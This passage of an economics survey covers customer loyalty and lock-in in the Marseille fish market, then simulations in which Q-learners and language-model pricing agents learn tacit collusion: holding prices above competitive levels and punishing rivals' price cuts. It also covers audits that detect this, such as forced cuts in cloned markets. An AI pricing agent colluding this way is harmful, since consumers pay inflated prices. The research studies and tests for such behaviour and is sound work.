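Suppose the buyer with $\beta = 0.3$ is loyal to a seller that yields a profit of 1, and the other seller raises its offer to 1.5. The equations then have a stable solution in which the buyer still makes 91% of its visits to the worse seller. The buyer earns more when it visits the better seller, but it does so too rarely to become attached to that seller. Based on these averages, the buyer leaves only when the better offer exceeds about 1.82.

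A seller can also worsen its terms without losing the buyer. If the alternative stays at 1, the favourite can cut the buyer's profit from 1 to about 0.82 before the buyer leaves. To win the buyer back, it must then offer considerably more than the profit at which the buyer left. Weisbuch and colleagues call this dependence on the past hysteresis. In their example, with $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, they report switching points at profits of 0.89 and 1.095. Their equation gives about 0.91 and 1.25, so the buyer is harder to win over than they report.

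These calculations leave out luck, which matters for a buyer with a short memory. Two or three chance visits in a row to the seller offering 1.5 could make this buyer prefer that seller, so it would probably switch eventually. Weisbuch and colleagues distinguish "infidelities", single visits elsewhere that change nothing, from "divorces", in which the buyer changes its favourite. In their basic simulations, divorces appeared only when $\gamma$ was above 0.3. When they added an afternoon session with leftover fish at lower prices, divorces appeared once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.1, because a buyer that tried another seller was more likely to be rewarded.

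This comes close to partner lock-in. The buyer still tries the better seller, but too rarely to act on what it finds. A buyer that never explored would be even worse off. Weisbuch and colleagues point out that if a buyer always went to the seller with the best record, that seller could keep raising its price until the buyer's profit turned negative.

### The Marseille fish market

The model grew out of records from the wholesale fish market in Marseille, which cover 237,162 transactions between January 1988 and June 1991. About 1,400 buyers, mostly retailers and restaurant owners, dealt with 45 sellers. Each deal was private, so a buyer could not look up what others had paid.

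Weisbuch and colleagues examined 1989 purchases of three kinds of fish by buyers who had been present for at least eight months. The counts for whiting and sole come from an earlier draft, *Empirical Evidence* (Weisbuch, 1997).

| Fish | Buyers | Largest seller's share of the market | Buyers who made over 95% of their purchases from one seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | 178 | 43% | 86 (48%) |
| Whiting | 229 | 27% | 55 (24%) |
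| Sole | 280 | 15% | 91 (33%) |

Purchases of sole provide the clearest evidence of loyalty. If buyers had chosen sellers in proportion to their size, the largest seller would have received about 15% of a typical buyer's purchases. Instead, a third of the buyers bought nearly all their sole from a single seller. In cod, one seller had 43% of the market, so some of the apparent loyalty could reflect its size, but that share is too small to explain why loyal buyers made 95% of their purchases from one seller.

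Many of the other buyers spread their purchases over several sellers. The published article (2000) describes a sharp division between buyers who learn to be loyal and those who continue to shop around, which is what a threshold would produce. Large buyers were also more loyal. Those who bought more than two tons of cod over 36 months made 85% of their transactions with their favourite seller, compared with 56% for smaller buyers. The model predicts this because frequent, profitable visits build stronger attachments. But sellers may also treat their large customers better, which would produce the same pattern even without the learning rule.

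Weisbuch and colleagues considered some of these alternatives. Sellers said they did not put fish aside for particular customers but had learned what "their" customers needed. Specialisation could not explain all of the loyalty either. The cod sellers fell into two groups, five that sold large quantities cheaply and 30 that sold small quantities at higher prices, and buyers in both groups were loyal even though they could choose other sellers of the same type.

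Auctions remove much of the personal dealing between buyers and sellers. Gallegati, Giulioni and colleagues (2010), in *What's that got to do with the price of fish?*, studied the market in Ancona, where three auctions run at the same time and the price falls until somebody buys. Relationships mattered less there than in Marseille, though buyers still showed significant loyalty. Private bargaining therefore probably explains part of the loyalty in Marseille, but buyers can become loyal to sellers without it.

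Records of completed sales can't show how much of the loyalty in either market was lock-in, because they leave out the offers that nobody accepted.

### Sellers that learn too

Sellers can treat regular customers differently from strangers. In *Evolving Market Structure*, Kirman and Vriend (2001) simulated the Marseille market with buyers who learned which sellers to visit and which prices to accept. The sellers also learned how much to stock, what to charge and how to treat loyal customers.

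In this simulation, the sellers happened to earn more revenue from loyal buyers and so learned to treat them better, which gave buyers a reason to become loyal. Prices also continued to differ between sellers, as they did in Marseille. The loyalty was at least partly justified, because a buyer that left its seller would have given up real advantages, even if that seller and the alternative had been identical when the buyer first met them. A researcher who compared only the terms that sellers offered to newcomers would mistake this loyalty for lock-in.

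Competition for customers can also limit how long one seller stays ahead. In *Dynamics of buyer populations in fresh product markets*, Ellouze and Fernandez (2024) model sellers who make themselves more attractive when they have few customers and become less accommodating when they have many. Some buyers always return to their previous sellers, while the rest respond to the sellers' attractiveness and to where other buyers go. The sellers' reactions could make customer numbers swing indefinitely, but Ellouze and Fernandez prove that the swings die out if sellers do not react too strongly, except perhaps in borderline cases. Their model tracks only the number of customers at each seller, so stable numbers do not imply that individual buyers stay with the same seller.

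It is unclear whether loyalty makes customers pay more. In *Price Dispersion in Dynamic Competition* (2024), buyers have better access to firms that have sold more in the past, and established firms always charge more than new ones. But Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) find that prices may fall when switching becomes costly, provided customers are not completely locked in, because a seller that expects customers to stay has more reason to attract them with a low price. A buyer that never compares prices, however, depends on other buyers to keep its seller's prices down.

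### Loyalty to a marketplace

Traders can also become loyal to a marketplace without being loyal to anyone in it. In *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets*, Alorić, Sollich and colleagues (2015) simulated traders who chose between two marketplaces and between buying and selling. Each marketplace set a single price and paired buyers and sellers at random. The traders all started out identical and learned much as the Marseille buyers did, but they formed attachments to four actions (buying or selling at either marketplace) instead of to two sellers.

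One marketplace set a price that favoured buyers and the other set a price that favoured sellers. When $\beta$ was 3.45, the traders formed a single population with weak preferences. When it was 7.14, they split into four groups, each of which mostly bought or mostly sold at one of the marketplaces.

Two of the groups specialised in actions that paid more per trade, such as buying where the price favoured buyers. The other two accepted less per trade but were on the side with fewer traders, so they found a trading partner whenever the price was acceptable to them. If everyone had insisted on the better price, nobody could have traded. Alorić and colleagues report that traders earned higher rewards in the divided market than in the undivided one.

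A trader could return to the same marketplace every day and deal with a different counterparty each time. A record of purchases made through one marketplace may therefore reflect loyalty to the marketplace rather than to any seller.

### How the freedom to leave disciplines a seller

*ACE Models of Endogenous Interactions* (Vriend, 2006), a survey of simulations in which agents choose whom to deal with, cites Skyrms and Pemantle's observation that a dissatisfied player can change either its strategy or its associates. A buyer that gets poor service can bargain harder or go elsewhere, and the option to leave may be enough to keep a seller from treating buyers badly.

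Suppose the box supplier earns 3 on an honest order and 5 when it ships thin boxes, and the buyer leaves after one bad delivery. If the supplier needs a week to find another customer, cheating earns 5 every second week, or 2.5 a week on average, which is less than the 3 a week it earns by being honest. If a new customer who knows nothing about the thin boxes is waiting every Monday, cheating earns 5 every week and losing the old customer has no effect. The buyer's freedom to leave therefore deters cheating only if customers are hard to replace or if they learn how the supplier has treated others.

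Reinforcement learners that can choose their partners can learn to cooperate, even when each is rewarded only for its own payoff. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) trained such agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The agents could choose partners on the basis of past play, and they learned to cooperate and to retaliate against cheaters. Because they could both avoid a cheater and retaliate within the game, the result does not show that avoiding cheaters would have been enough to sustain cooperation.

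A seller has little incentive to treat a locked-in buyer well, because the buyer will not leave. Cooperation among rival sellers would mean high prices, which would not benefit customers.

### Measuring lock-in

A simple measure of loyalty is the share of its orders that a buyer gives to its main seller. This share should be compared with the share expected by chance, because even a buyer that chooses at random will tend to order more from some sellers than others. A buyer that places four orders at random among four sellers gives its main seller 53% of them on average. Over 100 orders, the figure falls to about 30%. A short record can therefore make a buyer that chooses at random look loyal. If the sellers differ in size, the comparison should also account for buyers choosing larger sellers more often.

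Concentration per buyer uses all the shares instead of only the largest. If buyer $i$ gives seller $j$ the share $s_{ij}$ of its orders, its concentration is

$$C_i = \sum_j s_{ij}^2.$$

$C_i$ is 1 for a buyer that uses a single seller and 0.25 for one that divides its orders evenly among four. The inverse, $1/C_i$, is the number of sellers the buyer effectively uses. For the buyer that makes 93% of its visits to one seller and 7% to another, it is about 1.15. Weisbuch and colleagues use the same formula with attachments in place of order shares.

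Regulators often calculate concentration for the whole market by adding up the squares of the sellers' market shares. That figure can completely miss loyalty. Suppose four buyers place equal numbers of orders with four sellers:

| How the buyers choose | Concentration per buyer | Concentration of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Each buyer uses a different seller every time it can, and divides its orders evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 |
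| Each buyer uses only one seller, and no two use the same one | 1 | 0.25 |
| All four buyers use the same seller | 1 | 1 |

When each buyer has its own seller, concentration is as low as it can be in a market with four sellers. Every buyer could be locked in, and the market shares would look the same as if everybody shopped around. Weisbuch and colleagues give a reason to expect buyers that learn from their own experience to become loyal to different sellers. Buyers that imitate each other are more likely to end up at the same one.

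Order shares and concentration measure only loyalty. To measure lock-in, a researcher can improve a neglected seller's offer and record how many buyers switch, and after how many orders. The result depends on the size of the improvement. On the averages calculated above, the buyer with $\beta = 0.3$ would stay if the other seller offered 1.5 but leave if it offered 1.9, so a single test could miss its lock-in or exaggerate it.

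The surplus forgone measures the cost of loyalty as the difference between what the buyer earned and what it could have earned from the best seller that would have served it. When the other seller offers 1.5, the buyer earns 1 on 91% of its visits and 1.5 on the rest, or about 1.04 on average. It forgoes 0.46 per visit, nearly a third of what was available. A buyer that is just as loyal to one of two identical sellers forgoes nothing. Some loss is unavoidable because no buyer can find the best seller without trying others, so a fair comparison would be with a program that explores sensibly, not one that already knows every offer.

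### Separating habit from justified preference

It is hard to tell from a buyer's order history whether they stay with a seller for good reasons or out of habit. Researchers can separate the two by randomising the first match. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 50 buyers to seller A for their first orders and 50 to seller B, then lets them choose freely. The two groups should be alike except for where they started.

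If both groups later place 80% of their orders with A, the buyers prefer A and the first match had no lasting effect. If the group that started with A gives A 93% of its orders and the other group gives it 7%, the first match explains nearly all of their choices. If the shares are 90% and 40%, buyers lean towards A, but the first match still shifts half of their orders.

This test shows whether history affects a buyer's loyalty, but not whether that loyalty is a mistake. In Kirman and Vriend's simulated market, a chance first meeting could lead to a relationship in which the seller treated the buyer better. The random assignment would then have caused the loyalty, but the buyer would still be right to stay.

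A researcher can test for lock-in by adding a new seller whose offer beats what the current seller gives its regular customers, including any priority in a shortage. Buyers that stayed for those advantages now have a reason to leave. To find out why some still don't, the researcher can tell half the buyers about the new offer and leave the others to discover it. If only the informed buyers switch, the uninformed ones had stopped looking, which is lock-in. If neither group switches, the reason may be the expense or trouble of changing suppliers, distrust of an unknown seller, or some benefit of the old relationship that the researcher failed to count. The same test works for language models that choose whom to deal with and for people in laboratory markets, although both may have expectations about a new seller before buying from it.

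## Simulated price competition between reinforcement learners

In theory, two patient sellers can settle on almost any price between the Nash price and the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues tested where learning programs settle by having pairs of Q-learners play the standard duopoly until their strategies stopped changing. The programs learned to charge well above the Nash price and to answer price cuts with price wars. Much of the later work extends or disputes this experiment.

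### Two Q-learners and a million rounds

Both sellers used the table of estimates and the fading exploration described earlier. Each table initially held what every price would earn against a rival that chose prices at random. The 15 possible prices ran from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. A memory of one round is enough for a long price war, because each round's low prices become the next round's memory.

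A session ended once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 possible situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 rounds when exploration faded quickly and several million when it faded slowly.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration fades. The average profit index lay between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations and was 0.85 for the one they study most closely. The sellers reached this level in different ways. In 28% of sessions both settled on the same constant price, in 37% they settled on different constant prices, and in the rest their prices moved in cycles, mostly of two rounds.

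The programs could still have set high prices by mistake, as Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless Q-learners probably did. So Calvano and colleagues calculated how much each program could have gained by switching to the best strategy against its rival's final one. In half of the sessions neither program could have gained anything, and on average the programs lost only 0.2% of profit by not switching.

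They also changed the programs so that threats could not work. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and the coarse price grid could account for up to 0.12 of that. Programs with no memory of past prices made similarly small gains. These learners therefore priced roughly competitively when competition was the only equilibrium, although in other markets spontaneous coupling without memory can raise prices.

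### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until a session had settled, forced one seller to cut its price for one round, and then returned control to its program. The rival cut its price in the next round too. Prices then climbed back gradually, and in most cases the price war ended within five to seven rounds.

When both sellers have settled at 1.78, one of the most common outcomes, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.32 per round. A seller that cuts to 1.60, its best one-round reply, gains about 0.03. Its rival then drops to about 1.54. If the first seller also drops to 1.54, it earns 0.25, so it loses about 0.07 in the first round of the price war alone. In more than 95% of cases, the rival's response made the best one-round cut unprofitable.

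The rival lowered its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the cut. A seller that cared only about current profit would answer a cut to 1.60 with about 1.53, so the rival's response to that cut was no harsher than ordinary competition. But such a seller would answer a cut to 1.74 with about 1.59, so the response to small cuts looks like punishment. Calvano and colleagues make a similar argument. After a small cut, both sellers' prices fell below the cut price before recovering, which would not happen if prices merely drifted back to their resting point.

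None of the programs learned to punish forever. This makes sense, because each program often picked prices at random during training, and permanent punishment would have ended the high prices after the first random deviation. In 92% of sessions, the final strategies led back to the usual prices from all 225 situations.

### More firms, uneven costs and new entrants

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time.

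| Change to the market | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Demand varies at random, by a smaller or larger amount | 0.80 or 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Products are interchangeable | Above 0.77 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

Economists expect collusion to be harder with more firms, and the index does fall as firms are added. But part of the decline occurs because each learner's table grows from 3,375 cells with two firms to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, so each cell is updated far less often. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more time to explore, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

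Entry and exit reduced collusion the most. The visiting firm stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average, which Calvano and colleagues consider rather short, since a round can be very brief when software sets prices. The programs punished price cuts only mildly, and a sizeable fraction of cuts were profitable. This is again partly due to the larger table.

### Taking turns

Online shops rarely change their prices at the same time, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, made Q-learners take turns setting prices. Each program observed only its rival's current price. The products were identical, so the cheaper seller got all the customers.

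With seven possible prices, the two programs reached a collusive equilibrium in 667 of 1,000 runs, meaning that profits were above Klein's competitive benchmark and neither program could do better against the other. In 241 of those runs, they charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one of the programs in these 241 runs to cut its price, the two undercut each other for a few rounds until one jumped straight back to the monopoly price, and the cut lost money overall.

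With 25 possible prices, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium, and prices repeatedly fell in small steps and then jumped. The same seller always made the jump, losing all its customers to its rival until prices met again. The rival typically earned about the monopoly profit or more, while the seller that jumped earned less and could have earned more with another strategy. Average profits were still well above the competitive benchmark, so customers would have paid too much with either seven or 25 prices. Only the outcome with seven prices fits the strict definition of tacit collusion.

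Taking turns also changes which remedies could work. Klein notes that his programs could not collude if they had to set prices simultaneously without a record of past prices. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' game already set prices simultaneously and use that record to punish each other, so requiring simultaneous pricing would have no effect unless they also lost the record of past prices.

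### Hidden actions and untried prices

In 2021 Calvano and his co-authors studied sellers that cannot see each other's actions. They adapted Green and Porter's market, in which Q-learners now chose quantities under uncertain demand. The Q-learners still learned to collude, as Green and Porter's theory allows.

The way a program learns seems to matter more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found competitive prices when Q-learners updated every estimate after each round. Suppose both sellers in the standard duopoly charge 1.925. An ordinary Q-learner records a profit of 0.34 for that price and learns nothing about the others. A program that updates every estimate also records that 1.66 would have earned 0.41, so it can learn that undercutting is more profitable without trying it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that high prices can disappear when the programs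 become slightly more intelligent. But a firm can calculate what 1.66 would have earned only if it has a good estimate of how many customers it would have won at that price, which a new seller may lack.

### Does more exploration lower prices?

In *Artificial intelligence: Can seemingly collusive outcomes be avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) suggest that Q-learners may reach high prices because they explore too little. Their traders buy, store and sell a good at the market price, as the owner of a large battery might. Klein reports that these traders also learned to keep prices above the competitive level. A regulator could partly prevent this by splitting the decisions among more agents, or by adding an agent that pursues the public's interest instead of profit.

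In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs tended to earn the highest profits when they explored extensively, as long as the exploration eventually ended. Den Boer and colleagues found the same tendency in a simplified version with two prices, where 55% of sessions ended in collusive strategies when exploration lasted for millions of rounds, compared with 1% when it ended within a few hundred.

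Exploration that never ends can instead make collusion harder to sustain. If a seller often picks prices at random, its rival has little reason to keep its own price high, because a random cut is likely to start a price war anyway. In the two-price game, den Boer and colleagues calculate that the most common collusive strategy stops being an equilibrium once each seller picks at random more than 29% of the time. They also find that a constant exploration rate below this threshold could produce much less collusion than a rate that fades over time. Whether the programs stop exploring may therefore matter more than how much they explore.

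### Collusion, or slow and faulty learning?

Den Boer and colleagues make the most detailed case against treating these results as a warning about real markets. They reduced the game to the Nash price and the monopoly price so that they could examine every strategy. With one round of memory each seller has only 16, and just three of these form an equilibrium when both sellers use them:

- Always charge the low price.
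- Charge the high price until somebody cuts, then charge the low price forever.
- Charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price if they did not. A cut then leads to one round of low prices, after which both sellers go back to the high price.

Of 1,000 simulated sessions, 41% ended with both sellers using a forgiving strategy, about 2% with both using a strategy of permanent punishment, and 4% with permanent competition. The remaining 53% did not end in an equilibrium, although prices could still be high. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the programs do not systematically learn to collude. That seems fair for the sessions as a whole, but more than nine in ten of those that reached an equilibrium reached a collusive one, based on either forgiveness or permanent punishment.

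They also object to the evidence from forced price cuts, because non-collusive strategies can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. The profit index can mislead as well. If each seller believes that its rival picks among the 15 prices at random, and charges whatever earns most against such a rival, both charge 1.58. Neither is threatening the other, but by the demand formula their profit index is about 0.38. An index of 0.85 is still much higher, but zero may be too low a baseline for judging it.

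The hardest objection to answer is that learning takes too long. At a typical setting, the sessions of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 rounds on average. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years to complete that many rounds, and one that changed them every five minutes would need eight. Den Boer and colleagues trace part of the delay to exploration. In their two-price game, the forgiving strategy cannot be an equilibrium until random pricing has become rare enough. After that, both programs must happen to choose the high price in the same round, several times in close succession, before either learns to favor it.

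The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 rounds carry more than 99% of the weight, so a firm that valued profits this way would not care what happened after 850,000 rounds. This argument may take the discount factor too literally. Klein points out that when rounds are short, a firm's true discount factor is much closer to 1, but Q-learning breaks down if the programmer sets it that high.

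Calvano and colleagues had already discussed the problem of speed in their original article, noting that profits start to rise above what random exploration would produce long before the programs settle down. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them, and each session takes a few seconds of computer time. A trained program that meets an unfamiliar rival loses most of its gains at first but relearns in less than a tenth of the original time. For a seller that changes prices hourly, a tenth of 850,000 rounds would still be almost ten years. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market.

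Faster algorithms would be a better answer, but the evidence on them is mixed. Den Boer and colleagues list several studies that report collusive behaviour among more advanced reinforcement learners, but they also cite Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, who found that greater sophistication led programs to defect to competitive prices. We therefore cannot assume that a faster program would do what a Q-learner does in less time.

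### Traders that stop trying large orders

Time is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where programs can interact millions of times within days or hours. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies reinforcement learners that trade on private information about what an asset is worth. Large orders move the price towards the asset's true value and use up the traders' advantage. The traders earn more as a group if they all trade less, but each can earn more for itself by trading more.

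Dou and colleagues describe two ways such trading programs can end up holding back. In the first, when a price movement suggests that one of them has traded too much, the others trade aggressively as punishment. In the second, which involves no threat, random price movements make some large orders lose money, and the programs abandon large orders because they look worse than they are.

Suppose a program's large orders earn 10 on average and its small orders always earn 8. One large order then loses 10 after an unlucky price movement. With a learning rate of 0.15 and no weight on the future, the program's estimate for large orders drops from 10 to 7, so it switches to small ones. If exploration has faded, the estimate stays at 7 because the program no longer places large orders. A lucky large order would also distort the estimate, but the program would keep placing large orders and soon correct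 the error. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it falls mainly on large orders because their profits vary more.

The box buyer makes the same mistake when it stays with its supplier after one late delivery from another. The mistake costs the buyer money, but it can make the traders richer, provided their competitors make it too. It also calls for a different remedy than punishment does. Making rivals' trades harder to see might weaken punishment, but it would not affect a program that has stopped trying large orders.

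### Three tests in an electricity market

In an electricity market, a few generators may bid against each other every day for years. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates four generators on a small network. In each round the generators submit bids, and the market operator buys the cheapest combination of power that the lines can carry. Each generator's program receives its own output, its own profit, and the price at every point in the network, but not its rivals' bids.

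The programs use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the Q-learner's table with neural networks. One network chooses a bid based on recent history, and another estimates that bid's long-run profit. Training lasted 100,000 rounds, far fewer than most Q-learners need.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs in 18 versions of this market. Markups were much higher when the power lines had limited capacity. That could be because a full line protects a local generator from competitors elsewhere, so it can charge more without colluding. To look for tacit collusion, they applied three tests to each of three versions with limited line capacity.

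| Test | The two markets with low demand | The market with medium demand |
|---|---|---|
| Make one generator bid for immediate profit and see whether rivals punish it | Rivals lowered their bids, which hurt the deviator, and later raised them again | No clear punishment |
| Retrain the programs with little memory and little concern for the future | Bids did not consistently fall, but the punishment disappeared | Little change |
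| Let every generator repeatedly make its best short-term reply | Profits rose at first and then mostly fell below the learned level | No such pattern |

The researchers conclude that behaviour in the two low-demand markets is consistent with tacit collusion, while prices in the third market are high because of the limits of the network. This result is useful because all three markets had high markups, so the difference would not have been clear from prices alone.

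The retraining test is weaker than the other two. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected shortsighted programs to bid lower, which would have shown that memory and patience were keeping prices high. Although bids did not consistently fall, the researchers counted the test as supportive because the programs no longer punished deviations. But programs with almost no memory of past rounds can hardly punish deviations, so this result was likely regardless of what had caused the high prices. The lack of a consistent fall in bids suggests that limited line capacity explains a good part of the markup in the low-demand markets too.

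Two features of the design also limit what the study shows about real generators. During training, the networks that estimated profits could use information about the whole market, including information that competing firms would not normally share, although the programs bid separately afterwards. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also selected the three markets for closer study, so finding signs of collusion in two of them cannot show what share of electricity markets is at risk.

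### From simulated sellers to real firms

In simulations, programs have learned to keep prices high and punish price cuts without being told to and without exchanging messages. Simulations cannot show how often firms' own software behaves this way, because that depends on which programs firms use and how they train them.

Most of these experiments pair a program with a copy of itself that starts learning at the same moment. Klein got similar results when he gave the two sellers different learning rates, but two firms that buy software from different companies would differ much more than that. Firms can also replace their software. Calvano and colleagues found little room to exploit their programs after learning had finished, but they left open whether a rival could exploit them during learning. Den Boer and colleagues found that a simple alternative could outperform Q-learning, so it is doubtful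 that two profit-seeking firms would both keep using Q-learning for a million rounds.

Price cuts are also harder to interpret in real markets. In the standard simulated duopoly, a seller has no innocent reason to cut a high price once exploration is over. A real shop may cut its price because its supplier has become cheaper, and its rival cannot easily tell this from an attempt to take its customers. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test lasting cost changes that only one firm can see, which might make collusion harder to sustain.

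They also propose that a competition authority that suspects collusion could demand the firms' actual pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, rather than guess what software the firms use. The authority could then force a price cut and watch how the programs respond, which it could never do with the managers of a human cartel.

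## Tests of whether a high price is enforced

Sellers can charge the same high price and earn the same profit, yet react differently when a rival undercuts them. Tran and Yu trained small language models as sellers in the standard duopoly and paired each one with a copy of itself. Two pairs charge 2.00, twice their unit cost, and earn about one and a half times the Nash profit. In one pair, a seller that cuts its price by 10% gains because its rival ignores the cut. In the other, the rival copies the cut, and the seller that made it loses money.

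Both pairs have a profit index of 0.96, so we cannot use the index to tell them apart. We cannot use past prices either if no agent ever cuts its price.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion genuine when sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation if they cut them, and spurious when the sellers are just missing a chance to earn more.

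To study the spurious kind, they simulated two Q-learners that had no memory of past prices, so neither could punish the other. Both sold identical products at a unit cost of 1, buyers would pay up to 2, and the cheaper seller served everyone. In equilibrium, both would charge about 1.07, the lowest of the 15 possible prices that was above cost.

The outcome depended on how the programs explored. Programs that picked prices at random, less and less often over time, almost always settled at 1.07. Others never picked at random and instead used optimistic initialisation. Their tables started with estimates higher than any price could earn, so each result fell short of its estimate and pushed the program towards prices it had tried less. These programs settled at prices well above cost.

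Calvano and colleagues gave both kinds of program a memory of one round. The optimistic programs still charged high prices when they gave almost no weight to future profits, even though the threat of later punishment could not have influenced them. The random explorers charged high prices only when they were patient, and then they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. They also punished forced price cuts, whereas the optimistic programs without memory or patience did not.

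Spontaneous coupling is another source of spurious collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that it also depends on how often the programs choose the same action as each other. A regulator examining a finished program may not know this history and would need to test how the program behaves now.

### How far an ordinary competitor follows a cut

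Even a rival that only maximises its current profit lowers its price when undercut, so forcing one agent to cut its price, as in the original experiment, does not by itself show that the rival is punishing the cut.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts its price by 10%, to 1.63. The demand formula implies that a seller maximising only current profit would charge 1.62 against a rival at 1.81 and 1.54 against a rival at 1.63. It would lower its price by about 0.08 in response to a cut of 0.18, and this ratio, 0.43 per unit of the cut, is the best-response baseline. Tran and Yu put the baseline between 0.29 and 0.44 in the standard duopoly, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. A rival that drops from 1.81 to 1.63 matches the full cut, a response of 1.00 per unit, far above the baseline. A rival that drops only to 1.74 responds by 0.39 per unit, about as much as a seller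 maximising only current profit would.

The baseline is how much an ordinary competitor would change its price, not the price it would charge. Suppose the rival answers a cut to 1.63 by charging 1.54, exactly what an ordinary competitor would charge. The ordinary competitor would have come down from 1.62, but the rival came down from 1.81, a drop of 1.5 for each unit of the cut. Its return to competitive pricing is therefore a punishment. The Q-learners in the original price-cut experiment could punish a large cut in this way without going below an ordinary competitor's price.

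If a high price is enforced, cutting it must also lose money, but a loss alone is weak evidence of enforcement. The seller that cuts to 1.63 gains about 0.039 in that round. If it then returns to 1.81 while its rival matches 1.63 for one round, it loses 0.098. If the rival drops only to the baseline of 1.73, the seller still loses 0.042, more than it gained. Tran and Yu acknowledge that near the monopoly price, the profit from a cut barely distinguishes a rival that punishes from one that only best-responds. A test therefore needs to check both the size of the rival's response and whether the cut is profitable.

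### Copying the market

Language models are also difficult to test because they may give different answers to the same prompt, so a rival's price could change after a price cut for unrelated reasons. Tran and Yu deal with this by cloning the running market, including each agent's history and notes. They force a one-round price cut in the clone and let both markets continue with the same random draws, so any lasting difference should come from the cut.

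The copies are not always identical in practice. When Tran and Yu cloned trading sessions without forcing any change, models they ran on their own servers gave the same answer in both copies 94–98% of the time, but models they reached through OpenAI's service did so only 23–45% of the time. These mismatches make the results for the latter models noisier but do not bias them.

The audit also includes placebos, agents that cannot collude because they either have no rival or care only about the current round. If a placebo produces the same cartel-like outcome, a threat is not needed to explain it.

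Changing the currency can reveal sellers that follow a fixed pricing rule. If every amount of money is multiplied by ten, the unit cost becomes 10, the Nash price 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25. Sellers in any equilibrium, collusive or not, would multiply their prices by ten. A seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost would go from 1.50, just above the Nash price, to 10.50, far below it. But a seller that always charges twice its cost would also multiply its price by ten, so this test would not detect it.

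Finally, Tran and Yu checked that the audit could detect agents known to punish. They told copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with one round at the Nash price. The copies lowered their prices by 1.72 for each unit of a rival's cut, and the cut lost money for the agent that made it.

### What the audit found among sellers

The table shows how some of the sellers in Tran and Yu's audit responded to a price cut by a copy of themselves. The cut was 10% for the language models and the most profitable one-round cut for the Q-learners. The price index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

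| Sellers | Price index | Rival's response per unit of the cut | Seller that cut its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | Lost |
| Small language model trained in self-play | 0.06 | 0.00 | Lost |
| Same model trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | Gained |
| Same model trained against a cheater, first run | 1.16 | 1.00 | Lost |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 0.13 | 0.23 | Unclear |
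| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

The Q-learners enforce their high prices, as the original experiment suggested. The small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned in self-play to add 0.50 to its cost whatever its rival did. It kept nearly the same markup when the currency changed, so its profits fell to about a tenth of the Nash level. The rival did not punish the price cut in this case, but the cut still lost money because the sellers were already close to the Nash price.

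When the same model trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which charged whatever the model had charged in the previous round, it learned instead to keep its price high, because a cut brought one good round followed by a bad one. But the rival never cut first, so the model had no opportunity to learn how to respond to a cut. When Tran and Yu paired the model with itself, both copies charged twice their cost, but neither punished cuts, and either could have gained about 0.39 of a round's Nash profit by undercutting the other. All three training runs ended this way.

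The cheater in the table is a scripted rival that normally charges the monopoly price but, from the third round on, undercuts it by 10–25% in about half the rounds. Only a costly price war stops the undercutting, and it does so for ten rounds. Over a 16-round training session, a seller would earn 5% more by fighting such wars than by any other response. The model learned to match the cheater's cuts but never to fight price wars. Matching paid off in the next round because the cheater then went back to the monopoly price.

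This habit can enforce a cartel when the model meets its own copy. In nine training runs that differed only in their random draws, seven produced pairs that held high prices, and four of those pairs made a 10% cut unprofitable. The other three also copied the cut, but the two sellers then took turns being the cheaper one, so the seller that had cut first still profited. In the remaining two runs, the copies ended up pricing at or below cost much of the time.

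Even the four enforcing pairs deter only large price cuts. They charge more than the monopoly price, so a seller can gain from a 2% cut even when its rival matches it. A 20% cut clearly reduces the seller's profit, and a 10% cut is close to break-even. In two of the four pairs the loss from a 10% cut was small, and in one of these it became a gain when Tran and Yu repeated the test. With nine runs, the true share of pairs that enforce the high price could be from 14% to 79%.

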